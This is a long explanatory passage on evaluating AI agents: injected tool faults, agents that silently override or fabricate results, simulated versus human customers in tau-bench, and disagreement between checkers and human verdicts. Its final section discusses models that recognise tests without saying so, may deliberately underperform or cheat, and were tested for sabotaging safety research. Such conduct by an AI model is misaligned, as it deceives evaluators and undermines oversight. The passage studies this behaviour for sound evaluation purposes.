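| Reading the result | Taking the price from the row | Taking the delivery charge |
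| Combining results | Subtracting a 15% fee from the price | Subtracting the fee twice |
| Noticing a wrong result | Questioning a price of 800.00 for an item that cost 80.00 | Refunding 680.00 |

Success at one part of a task is weak evidence of success at the others. In *EmailBench* (2026), a test of agents on office email, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 1,170 tool calls and only four failed, but it passed a much smaller share of the scenarios. A call can run without error and still do something the user didn't ask for.

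Failed calls are also ambiguous because they can have several causes. *MCPToolBench++* (2025) lists wrong parameters, service errors and empty results among the main ones in its logs. With map tools, for example, models sometimes supplied coordinates outside the valid range. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) recommends recording the cause of a failed call as well as the symptom, because a bad argument and an outage need different fixes.

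Arithmetic tasks give particularly poor evidence about two of the five parts, choosing to call a tool and noticing a wrong result.

### Sums a model can do itself

In one run from *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, an agent with a unit-conversion tool did every conversion from memory. A language model judge gave it 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task and 1.2 for using appropriate tools. Tool faults don't affect an agent that never calls the tool. When the experimenters injected faults, the unit-conversion task lost only 19% of its score, compared with 97% for a task that needed live data about games. Conversion also takes fewer calls, which probably explains part of the difference.

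In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) tested what agents do when a calculator is wrong. They gave eight models 500 school word problems from the public GSM8K collection and ran each problem with two random seeds. The prompt told the models to use the calculator and didn't mention that it might fail. A program corrupted each calculator call with probability 0.15. It either changed whole-number results by 1 or 2 or swapped two of their neighbouring digits, and it shifted other results by 5%.

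To estimate the damage from faults, the researchers compared runs in which the first calculator result was wrong with runs in which it was right. Comparing all runs with a fault to all runs without one would have been misleading, because a struggling agent makes more calls and so encounters more faults. For the model nemotron-3-ultra, that comparison gives a gap of about 26 percentage points, while the first-call comparison gives 8.4.

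A wrong first result lowered final accuracy by 5 to 13 points for seven of the eight models. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, fell from 94.6% to 88.0%. The eighth, Llama-3.1-70B, fell from 77.4% to 23.6%. Llama used the wrong value in 63% of traceable cases, compared with at most 11% for the other seven.

Models often corrected the calculator's errors without mentioning them. In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and Claude Opus 4.8 used 6 in its next step without a second call or any comment. Adeniji and colleagues call this a silent tool-output override. By their automatic count, the share of traceable faults overridden this way ranged from 10% for nemotron-3-ultra to 85% for Mistral-Large-3.

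A model that corrects a calculator's answer for 2 × 3 from 5 to 6 knows the right answer already. That is useful, but it is weak evidence that the model would question a wrong price returned by a tool. The models may also have known some of the final answers, since the problems come from the GSM8K training set. A tester can measure how much the calculator matters by running the same problems without it. If accuracy barely changes, the score mostly measures the ability to solve word problems.

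### Values a model cannot work out

For the second task, Adeniji and colleagues wrote or collected 280 chemistry questions about 22 molecules, with answers computed from 57 stored records. Some questions ask for a single energy, many ask for the difference between two, and a few ask for the energy of a reaction, which takes three to six lookups. The agent has a search tool that turns a molecule's name into a standard text code, a retrieval tool that returns the stored value, and the same calculator as before.

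Each call again had a 15% chance of a fault. A faulty search returned another molecule's code. A faulty retrieval returned the value for a similar molecule or a neighbouring condition, or a value that was 0.5 to 3% off the correct one.

With no tool faults, the five models in this experiment scored between 93% and 100% on the chemistry questions. Llama scored 93.2%, although it scored only 77.4% on the word problems even when its first calculator result was right. The chemistry questions mostly require the agent to follow a set procedure, while a word problem requires it to work out which calculations to do.

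With faults, accuracy fell to between 65.5% and 73.3%. When the first retrieved value was wrong, accuracy was between 2% and 4% for every model. The table shows how often each model used a wrong result, as a share of traceable cases, and how often it repeated a faulty calculation.

| Model | Arithmetic: used a wrong calculation | Arithmetic: repeated it | Chemistry: used a wrong calculation | Chemistry: used a wrong stored value |
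|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 8% | 65% | 100% | 99% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3% | 41% | 72% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63% | 0% | 75% | 97% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 10% | 1% | 23% | 92% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4% | 69% | 22% | 100% |

On chemistry, no model repeated a single faulty calculation. The researchers think this is because a model can check small whole numbers without a calculator, but not energies such as −46.2465. They claim only the direction of the effect, because the calculator's errors also differed between the tasks. Their explanation fits gpt-oss-120b and Gemma well, but it fits Mistral and gpt-oss-20b less well because these two usually replaced the wrong result with the right one, so they could apparently do the arithmetic. The evidence for gpt-oss-20b comes from only 27 cases.

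Models repeated only 2 of 718 faulty lookups. Adeniji and colleagues call this a structural limit rather than a lapse, because a model has nothing to compare a retrieved energy with. But a second lookup would have returned the right value 85% of the time, since the program decided separately for each call whether to corrupt the result. The models had no particular reason to repeat a lookup, and repeating every one would double the work. Repeating lookups also wouldn't help if a real database stored the wrong value.

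If agents accept whatever they retrieve, their accuracy depends mainly on how many faults the experimenter injects. Suppose an agent never notices a fault, and any fault makes its answer wrong. It would get 85% of single lookups right. Finding the difference between two stored values takes two lookups and one calculation, so it would get about 61% of those right (0.85³). The scores of 65.5% to 73.3% lie between these figures. Doubling the fault rate would lower the 61% to 34% without any change in the agent.

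Faulty searches did less harm. The four models that called the search tool regularly used the wrong molecule in only 10 to 21% of traceable cases. They often gave the molecule's name straight to the retrieval tool and never needed the code, so these rates don't show that they noticed the error.

The very low accuracy after a wrong first retrieval suggests that the models had not memorised the stored values. They could have, because the molecules are real and the records come from public logs. A correct answer about unpublished, invented records, such as E-Bench's, is better evidence that the agent used the tool than a correct sum is.

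### Labels for what an agent was doing

The program that Adeniji and colleagues used to measure checking counts a check whenever an agent repeats a calculation it has already sent to the calculator. It misses silent overrides and wrongly counts some loops as checks.

One of the researchers reviewed 81 of these labels and agreed with 67, or 83%. The reviewer found no check in 75 of the runs, so a program that always answered "no" would have agreed with the reviewer more often. Cohen's κ, which allows for chance agreement, was only 0.29 out of a possible 1. In 12 of the 14 disagreements, the program reported a check where the reviewer found none.

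Two other annotators then judged 40 randomly chosen runs without seeing any labels. They agreed on whether the final answer was correct in every run, but their κ on whether the agent had verified a result was also 0.29. The difficulty therefore lies partly in the concept of verification, not only in the program. *When Tools Lie* (2026), which corrupts at most one tool result per mathematics problem, uses a broader definition that includes cross-checking by a different method, so the same run could count as including a check under one definition but not the other.

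Adeniji and colleagues recommend publishing each automatic label with the evidence for it, any human correction, and a note on whether the run ended early. Early endings can greatly change a score. On the chemistry questions without faults, gpt-oss-20b would have scored 52% if the researchers had counted every run, but it scored 97% on the runs that the server handled properly. In the other runs, the server returned the model's tool calls as plain text, so the harness never executed them.

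### Two other fault studies

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* uses 24 multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard that involve simulated services such as travel booking and share trading. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) introduces 30 tasks that use a real file system, small databases and a local web server. Most of these tasks, like the chemistry questions, involve data that a model cannot work out for itself.

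| | Arithmetic and chemistry | Berkeley tasks | File and database tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Eight and five | Six | Four |
| Faults | Wrong results only | Three explicit errors and one wrong result | Nine types, including refusals and missing rows |
| On a second call | A new 15% chance of a fault | The tool works | Some types always recur, others clear half the time |
| Sign of noticing | A repeated call | What the agent writes next | None, only the final answer |

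In the Berkeley tasks, a language model judged whether the agent had treated a tool's result as a problem. By this measure, agents did so in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, such as a timeout, 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value, and 26.8% of trials in which the tool had worked. Compared with working tools, wrong values raised the rate by 32 points and explicit errors by about twice as much.

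Agents still noticed faults far more often in the Berkeley tasks than in the chemistry experiment. The two studies measure noticing differently, and their faults also differ. In the Berkeley tasks, the program changed numbers by 20 to 60%, removed an item from a list or replaced a field. The agent could sometimes see a contradiction, for example when a car's fuel level exceeded the size of its tank. In the chemistry experiment, a stored energy that was 2% too high contradicted nothing the agent had seen.

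The two studies also define recovery differently. In the Berkeley tasks, an agent recovered if it ended with the same environment state as in its own fault-free run. Two fault-free runs matched 63.3% of the time, and the rate after a wrong value was 60.4%, so wrong values seem to do little harm. Only removing a tool clearly lowered the rate, to 39.9%. But this measure misses any wrong value that the agent reports to the user without writing it to a database.

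Kaynar and colleagues graded the final answer. Across 2,100 runs with a planned fault, agents gave a correct answer in 45.6%, admitted failure or gave no answer in 37.1%, and asserted something wrong or unsupported in 17.3%. Agents made wrong or unsupported claims in 38.3% of runs when the tool returned only part of the data, but in 15.3% when it refused access. In one run, the agent received half the rows in a sales table, added them up and reported total revenue of 32,000 instead of the correct 48,750.

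The researchers then kept the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents asserted a wrong or unsupported answer in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with a refusal. This is good evidence that the content of the tool's reply causes the difference.

Kaynar and colleagues call such answers fabrications. The word suits an agent that invents a figure after a refusal, but it is less apt for the sales total, because the agent correctly added the rows it had received. The same grading would count nearly every answer based on a wrong stored energy in the chemistry task as a fabrication.

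The distinction affects which remedies work. One remedy used a second model to monitor the agent and code to compare its answer with the tool results. It cut the overall rate of wrong assertions from 17.3% to 10.8%. With partial data, the rate fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, because a total of the rows received matches the tool results even when other rows are missing.

Instructions didn't help with undetected faults in either study. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report missing data and never invent values. This reduced wrong assertions after refusals but not after partial data. In the Berkeley tasks, telling two models to check every result barely changed detection.

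The two studies' findings on reasoning are compatible, although they seem to conflict. In the Berkeley tasks, models trained to reason at length mentioned faults 9.3 points less often than their ordinary counterparts. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped agents from writing out their reasoning, wrong assertions rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. The Berkeley study compares different models by what they mention, while Kaynar and colleagues compare the same models by their final answers. A reasoning model that silently corrects an error would count as missing it in the first study and as correct in the second.

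### When a missed fault is a failure

An agent that uses a wrong value may have ignored evidence against it or may never have seen any. *SSCBench* separates these cases by recording when the evidence appears. In one fault type, a booking tool reports that it has changed a flight but leaves the reservation as it was. The agent can discover this by rereading the reservation. If it has already done that, telling the customer that the flight was changed looks worse.

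The researchers ran 1,191 trials with faults in two τ-bench environments. In 44 of them, the agent relied on the false information and evidence against it appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the affected fact in 17 trials and afterwards in the other 27, so it would be wrong to count most of the 44 as cases of ignoring the evidence.

A lookup task that includes a contradiction can test whether the agent notices it. For example, the invented shop could return a price of 800.00 when the customer's message mentions paying 80.00. This differs from Gurram's injected arguments, where the tool correctly answered a wrong request. Without a contradiction, the task can still measure whether agents look values up and combine them correctly, but not carelessness.

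### Faults that can be replayed

*ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) attaches a fault plan to each of 6,800 tasks involving records, files, information retrieval and scheduling. The plan specifies the fault and its trigger, such as the second call to a particular tool. The five kinds of fault are changed formats, rate limits, timeouts, authorization failures and misleading error messages. With a fixed seed, an agent that makes the same calls encounters the same faults.

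Each task also limits the number of steps, calls and retries. One measure is the share of tasks that an agent solves within k calls:

S(k) = (tasks solved with at most k calls) / (all tasks)

Sigdel and Baral tested three scripted programs, none of which used a language model, on 1,000 tasks. Each program solved 25% of them. The success rate within k calls, S(k), was the same at 4, 8, 16 and 32 calls, so no successful run needed more than four.

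The simplest program never recovered from a timeout but solved 49.9% of the timeout tasks. A program that could repair its calls recovered in 50.2% of the timeout tasks and solved the same share. Passing a timeout task is therefore poor evidence that an agent can recover. None of the programs solved a task with a rate limit or an authorization failure. These results don't show whether such tasks are very hard or impossible, but tests with capable agents would help to settle that.

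Sigdel and Baral describe the benchmark as "synthetic and intentionally controlled" and recommend using it alongside tests on live systems. Replaying a fault makes the comparison fairer, but the fault may still be atypical of real services.

### How injected faults compare with real ones

The kinds of fault that experimenters inject also occur in practice. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) sorts 833 confirmed fault reports into 27 subcategories. The 55 developers of such servers surveyed for the paper had experienced 20 of the 27 on average.

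How often faults occur is harder to establish. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* uses a language model to classify 57,240 discussion threads from public code repositories. In the mix of faults derived from these threads, 71.2% are explicit errors, 19.1% are wrong or malformed results and 9.7% are delays or missing replies. These are shares of reported faults, and they don't give the chance that a call fails because people don't open threads about calls that worked.

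The reports also leave out some faults. Developers are unlikely to report a wrong value that nobody noticed, so the true share of quiet faults may be higher. Brief faults may also be undercounted, because they can disappear before anyone investigates them. They make up only 0.75% of the mix, while 91.3% of the faults are permanent. Even with this bias, the mix differs greatly from the Berkeley tasks, where every fault clears after one call. Agents that recover by retrying may do worse with real services than the Berkeley results suggest.

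Real error messages can also be less helpful than injected ones. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, collected 3,001 error messages from 150 widely used servers. Many give instructions that an agent with only the server's tools cannot follow, such as running a terminal command. In tests on Berkeley tasks with a rate limit, 6% of runs recovered after the message "Wait before retrying", compared with 88% when the message named the call to repeat. A single detection rate for explicit errors doesn't show this kind of difference.

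The quiet faults that researchers have found in real tools mostly involve missing information, so they resemble the half-empty sales table more than the calculator that is off by one. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, examined 15 biology tools and confirmed 91 cases in which a call appeared to succeed but returned an inadequate reply without warning. The most common problem was missing data or fields, with 38 occurrences. For example, one database left out a model's organism although its website displayed it. The researchers looked for faults where the documentation suggested there might be some, so the 91 cases don't show how common such faults are.

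The arithmetic experiment also had faults that were not part of its design. Of the 1,000 runs with Mistral, 340 ended in a server error, usually because the harness required a tool call on the first turn and the model replied in prose. The 34% failure rate is real for this model on one shared server, but the failures came from the connection between the model and the harness, and 319 of them occurred before the calculator had returned anything.

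## Simulated users and human judgements of success

In most of the tasks described so far, the agent receives a complete request and then works alone. Real customers often leave out details and answer questions during the conversation. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) gives the agent a simulated customer to talk to. Later researchers replaced that customer with people, which makes τ-bench one of the few agent benchmarks where simulated and human customers can be compared.

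### A conversation in τ-bench

τ-bench has a retail part with 1,000 orders and 115 tasks, and an airline part with 2,000 reservations and 50 tasks. The agent has a written policy and tools that read or change the database. The tools enforce some of the policy's rules, for instance by rejecting a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile. The agent has to apply other rules itself, such as how many bags a passenger must pay for.

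The simulated customer follows a private instruction. In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The model playing her receives the agent's messages but not its tool calls, and ends the conversation by writing a stop marker.

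The checker then calculates a reward:

r = r_action × r_output

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the answer key, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every required piece of information. In Mei's case, the only permitted change is the return of the water bottle, and the agent must mention 54.04 and 41.64.

This works only if the instruction leads to a single correct outcome. If the instruction didn't say how Mei wants her refund, two equally good conversations could end with different databases. Yao and colleagues therefore ran an agent on each draft, read the conversation, removed ambiguities and tried again. Even so, they traced four of the 40 failed retail runs they examined to typing errors or ambiguities in the customer's instructions, which they then fixed.

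Yao and colleagues say that a reward of 1 may be necessary for success but not sufficient. For example, an agent that breaks the policy by processing a return without asking for confirmation can still pass. When they removed the policy from the agent's prompt, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the retail tasks. A good retail score is therefore weak evidence that an agent follows written rules.

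The simulated customer adds a second source of randomness. Yao and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for the agent and 1 for the customer, so a pass^k score reflects variation in both. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that a τ-bench customer also cannot decline the goal. The paper compares simulated shoppers with real purchase records and found that simulators misrepresented mainly the shoppers who ended up not buying.

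### People in the customer's place

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran all 165 τ-bench tasks with people playing the customer. They recruited 451 adults in the United States, who read the customer's instruction and chatted with an agent based on GPT-5.2. Three separate groups each covered every task once, for a total of 495 conversations. The researchers then ran the same tasks and agent with 31 simulators as the customer.

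The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations when people played the customer. Most general-purpose models produced a higher success rate in that role, up to 77.8%. The agent, tasks and checker stayed the same, so the difference must come from the customers or from chance.

The simulators also behaved differently from people. The table shows the percentage of customer messages with each feature.

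| Feature | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Politeness, such as "please" or "thanks" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Uncertainty, such as "maybe" | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| A change of approach, such as "let's try" | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. A person playing the customer gave short replies and revealed details only when asked, which took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences and finished in three turns. People were more accusatory than any simulator, and simulators tended to suggest something else when the agent made a mistake. The researchers conclude that simulators give agents an "easy mode".

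The success rates differ, but the experiment does not establish which behaviour causes the difference. On 50 of the tasks, the researchers tried to make GPT-5-mini more realistic by telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But the share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and emotional messages became rarer.

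The four models trained specially to imitate people or play characters produced success rates below 63.6%. Zhou, Sun and colleagues blame poor instruction-following, and their transcripts support this explanation. One of the four, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* interprets an earlier experiment with such models differently, taking low success rates as a sign that the models expose weaknesses that polite simulators hide.

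The people were also playing a role and did not actually have a purifier to return. The researchers kept only conversations that a language model judged to be adequate role-play. The 63.6% success rate therefore applies to fairly careful role-players, and the rate with real customers could be higher or lower.

### The User-Sim Index

The researchers combine their comparisons into a score from 0 to 100, the *User-Sim Index* (USI). Four of its six components, D1 to D4, cover communication style, how the customer gives information, clarification, and reactions to errors. Each component averages several measures. For a measure with value M among simulated customers and H among people, the score is:

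Dice = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

The score is 100 when the figures for the model and for people are identical. For very short messages, the figure is 1.0% for GPT-4o and 29.0% for people, so the score is 100 × 2 / 30, or about 7. The score for politeness is about 48.

Another component, the *expected calibration error* (ECE), compares the agent's success rate with simulators to its success rate with people. It is the average absolute difference between the two rates across groups of tasks sorted by difficulty, with larger groups given more weight. The last component, Eval, measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings in a survey after the conversation.

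USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people scored 92.9 when compared with each other. DeepSeek scored 87.6 on reactions to errors but only 45.1 on communication style. More capable models did not always simulate customers better. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.9, while the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 73.3.

Some of the index is less reliable than a single score makes it appear. The "reactions to errors" component counts emotional or accusatory words in all messages, whether or not the agent has just made an error. The paper also reports different calibration errors in its main results and its appendix for many of the same simulators. GPT-4o-mini's is 0.382 in the main results and 0.123 in the appendix, which raises its USI from 67.8 to 72.1. DeepSeek ranks first in both versions.

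The index compares averages, so a simulator could score well even if individual customers asked for the wrong things. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, a separate team, studied this problem in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), using simulated users who commission work such as web apps and games. They deliberately spoiled a simulator in ten ways, such as changing the user's goal or telling the user to approve broken work. Three earlier sets of measures each detected only five or six of the ten, and their combined scores even favoured users who approved broken work. The team's own measures detected all ten, but the team had also designed the faults.

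### People in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) also replaced the simulated customer with people living in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent was GPT-4o.

The researchers first changed only the model that played the customer. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a difference of almost nine points. τ-bench may have been in the newer model's training data, so the researchers can't tell how much of the difference comes from greater ability.

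To choose tasks for the study with people, the researchers first ran the agent five times on each task with a simulated customer. They then picked three tasks at each success count from zero to five, which gave 18 tasks with an average simulated success rate of 50%. Each participant attempted four of them.

With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, and the calibration error was 15.1 points. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator, its success rate with people was 39.0%.

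Chance partly explains the result for the hardest tasks. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time fails all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵), so some of these tasks were probably possible, and a second set of simulated runs would have produced a few successes too. Chance explains the result at the 60% level less well. The average across all retail tasks was about 68%, so a second set of runs would be more likely to raise the success rates of those tasks than to lower them. But each level has only three tasks, and one unusual task could account for much of the gap.

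The researchers recruited two groups in the United States, White speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The agent succeeded on 50.6% of the SAE speakers' tasks and 39.4% of the AAVE speakers' tasks, a significant difference after adjustment for age, education and experience with AI. The calibration error was 11.7 points for SAE speakers and 20.3 for AAVE speakers. Race and dialect vary together in this design, so the study can't show that dialect causes the gap. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the simulator's error was largest for AAVE speakers and people in India, at 18.9 points each. Success rates did not differ significantly between countries.

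| | 165-task study | Four-country study |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Tasks with people | 115 retail, 50 airline | 18 retail |
| Success with people | 63.6% | 45.2% in the United States |
| Success with simulators | Up to 77.8%, mostly above people | 50% by the choice of tasks |
| Direction of the error | Mostly too high | Too low on the hardest tasks, too high on others |

Both studies found that simulators are too polite and that the choice of simulator changes the agent's score. Their results differ on how much simulators inflate success overall. In the four-country study, the average for speakers of Standard American English almost exactly matched the simulator's 50%, although the rates at individual levels did not. Since the agents, tasks and simulators all differed, both results can be right. It would therefore be a mistake to apply a single correction to every simulated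 score, such as subtracting ten points.

### Following instructions and resembling people

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measures only whether a simulated customer follows the benchmark's instructions, and states that this is not a measure of human realism. A simulator can follow its instructions perfectly without resembling a person, who might ignore them.

They used 375 tasks from newer versions of τ-bench in four areas: telecom, airline, retail and banking. Claude Opus 4.8 turned each customer's instructions into a list of conditions, usually four to eight, and later judged whether each conversation met them. A conversation's score is the product of its results:

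f = c₁ × c₂ × … × c_m

Each c is 1 if the customer met that condition and 0 if not, so one violation makes f 0 for that conversation. The *User Fidelity Score* is the average of f over all conversations.

Jain and Sandhu tested GPT-5.5 as the agent with seven simulators. The agent's average reward ranged from 0.644 to 0.796, a spread of 15.2 points. The spread falls to 7.6 points without GPT-5.4-mini, the simulator that followed its instructions least well.

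In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the simulated customer had broken its instructions. In one telecom task, the customer said it was turning off the phone's airplane mode but never called the tool to do it. The most common violation, found in 480 conversations, was giving information before the agent asked for it, which the instructions explicitly forbade. The customer strayed from its goal in 134 conversations.

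| Violation | Average change in the agent's pass rate |
|---|---|
| Straying from the goal | −51.5 points |
| Giving information too early | −4.3 points |

In successful conversations, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls on average when the customer gave information too early. It therefore passed without doing some of the information-gathering that the task was meant to test. This threatens construct validity and cannot be detected from the reward alone.

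These results weaken the "easy mode" explanation for the gap in success between simulators and people. Pass rates fell slightly on average when simulators disclosed details early, but they should have risen if early disclosure made tasks much easier. Jain and Sandhu did not assign disclosure at random, and a weaker agent than GPT-5.5 might benefit more from it, but the simulators' habit of volunteering details probably explains only a small part of the gap.

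A better explanation may be that people stray from their instructions. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, matched for difficulty, and judged who was responsible for each failure.

| Responsible for the failure | With people | With simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | 62.2% | 40.0% |
| Agent | 24.5% | 48.9% |
| Both | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| Other | 2.2% | 8.9% |

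Suppose a participant is instructed to return a lamp and a chair but forgets to mention the chair. The agent returns the lamp correctly, but the checker records a failure because the database doesn't match the answer key. A real customer has no hidden instruction, so the same conversation would be an ordinary lamp return. Even if she had also meant to return a chair and forgot, few shop owners would blame the agent.

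The benchmark's aims of valid scoring and a realistic simulated customer conflict. The answer key is valid only if the customer wants exactly what the instruction says. Real people forget things, change their minds and settle for less, so a more lifelike customer makes a fixed key less appropriate. A benchmark builder who wants both has to work out the key from what the customer actually asked for, which takes more than comparing the database with a stored copy.

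The fidelity score also has errors. The same model wrote the conditions and judged the conversations, and one author checked only a small sample. The customer failed to take a required action on the phone in 54 telecom conversations, but 23 of these still met every condition that applied.

### Two verdicts on the same conversation

Zhou, Sun and colleagues also asked the participants whether the agent had completed their task. People judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

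| | Checker: pass | Checker: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Participant: success | 211 | 127 |
| Participant: anything else | 104 | 53 |
| Total | 315 | 180 |

The two verdicts agree in 264 of the 495 conversations, or 53%, which is no better than chance. Participants were slightly more likely to report success when the checker recorded a failure than when it recorded a success. This disagreement does not show that the checker is wrong unless the participants could tell whether the task had succeeded.

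Participants often couldn't tell whether the agent had succeeded. The chat window showed some of the agent's tool calls, but participants couldn't inspect the final database or compare it with the key. In one τ-bench run from 2024, a simulated customer wanted a less bright lamp, and the agent recommended the wrong one, which the customer accepted without checking. A person who similarly trusted the agent would report success, while the checker would correctly record a failure. An unknown share of the 127 conversations in the top right cell are like this.

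Refusals account for much of the opposite disagreement. The survey let participants answer "No due to a policy issue, which the agent clearly explained", and 81% of the conversations with this answer had a reward of 1. The agent should refuse requests that the rules forbid, so the customer and the checker don't really disagree in these cases. The 33% seems to include them. If it does, the paper's other figures imply that about 60 of the 104 conversations in the second row of the left column were explained refusals, and that participants judged only about 44 to be failures or partial successes.

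Participants' reports still differ from the checker's verdicts when those refusals are counted as good outcomes. On the same assumption, participants reported success or an explained refusal in about 86% of the conversations that the checker passed and 78% of those it failed. A refusal can also be wrong, and a customer who hears a confident explanation may not realise that the policy allowed the request.

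The checker also makes mistakes, for example on the 24 faulty airline tasks that Rabanser and colleagues left out. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, reports that even the revised τ-bench contains tasks that are impossible or have more than one valid outcome. Even if all 24 airline tasks were also faulty in this experiment, they would account for only 72 conversations, fewer than the 127 cases where participants reported success and the checker recorded a failure. Some retail tasks may also have been faulty, but nobody has published a count for this experiment.

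To find out how often each verdict is wrong, someone would have to read the conversations alongside the policy, the database and the customer's actual request. Without that, the disagreement mainly shows that the two verdicts measure different things. The checker measures whether the agent and customer together produced the outcome in the benchmark's instruction. It doesn't measure whether the agent followed every rule or, as the credit for empty replies shows, whether it helped the customer at all. The participant's answer measures *perceived success*, or whether the customer believes at the end of the chat that the agent did the job.

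A shop owner needs evidence that the agent handled the request correctly and that the customer was satisfied. A customer who leaves happy will complain later if no refund arrives, and one who gets the correct refund may still find the conversation so confusing that they never return. The checker passed 64% of the 495 conversations and participants reported success in 68%, but both results were positive in 211, or 43%. Including explained refusals would raise that share to about 55%.

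## Agents that recognise an artificial setting

An agent may notice that its customers or tools are artificial. Models working on simulated tasks sometimes write in their reasoning that the situation looks like a test. A model shows *evaluation awareness* when it treats its situation as a test rather than ordinary use.

Definitions of evaluation awareness differ. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term for both recognising a test and adjusting to it. *Propensity Inference* (2026) also counts a suspicion that the environment is simulated. It is clearer to ask separately whether a model can recognise an artificial setting, whether its output mentions this, and whether its behaviour changes.

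Most current models can distinguish tests from real use fairly well when asked. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), 12 models read 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions per transcript, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The chance that a random test transcript scored higher than a random real one was between 0.76 and 0.89, depending on the model, where guessing would give 0.5. The models may be partly recognising style, since in a separate experiment with only real sessions, 11.25% of the variation in scores came from which model had produced the session.

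A model may recognise a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 had a detection rate of 12.5% and its successor, Opus 4.6, had 45.5%. But the rate at which they mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so the newer model would have seemed less aware to someone who read only the transcripts.

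The evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes how a model behaves. In some of the experiments that Donnelly and colleagues review, adding or removing thoughts about testing changed how often a model acted covertly. In others, similar edits had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight models.

### Why tendencies are harder to test than abilities

An agent's awareness that a setting is artificial matters most for claims about its tendencies, meaning what it would choose to do. Suppose an agent refunds 80.00 instead of 68.00, then notices the mistake. If it suspects that the shop is invented, it may report the error because someone is watching, or ignore it because nobody has lost any money. Neither choice shows what it would do in a real shop. AgentHarm, whose score is a proxy for harm, has this problem because refusing a request is a choice.

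Claims about ability are safer, because an agent that knows the shop is invented still has to look up the price of an order. But to read a score as a measure of ability, we have to assume that the agent tries its best and works as the builder intended. Li and colleagues point out that a model that recognises a test may *sandbag* (deliberately underperform) or cheat by exploiting what it knows about tests. Sandbagging lowers the score and cheating raises it. A failure may therefore not show that the agent can't do the task, though a pass without cheating still shows that it can.

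### The UK AI Security Institute's case study

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the Institute's tests of whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company, working in an imitation of the coding tool Claude Code. The tests used Petri, an open-source program in which a second model plays the user and writes the tools' replies. Without guidance, the second model sometimes invented suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake replies. The researchers therefore intercepted Claude Code's real requests and used them to build a closer imitation.

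They distinguish two causes of awareness. *Task-driven awareness* comes from what the model has to do, such as changing another model's values. *Environment-driven awareness* comes from unrealistic surroundings, such as a fake-looking tool reply. The researchers separated the two as follows:

1. They collected records of the Institute's own work with Claude Code.
2. A language model summarised each session as a task.
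3. They ran these ordinary tasks in the simulated environment and asked the models to tell the results from the original sessions. Because the tasks matched, differences in the environment should be the main clue.
4. They ran the sabotage scenarios in the same environment and compared them with the same real sessions. Here the tasks differed too.

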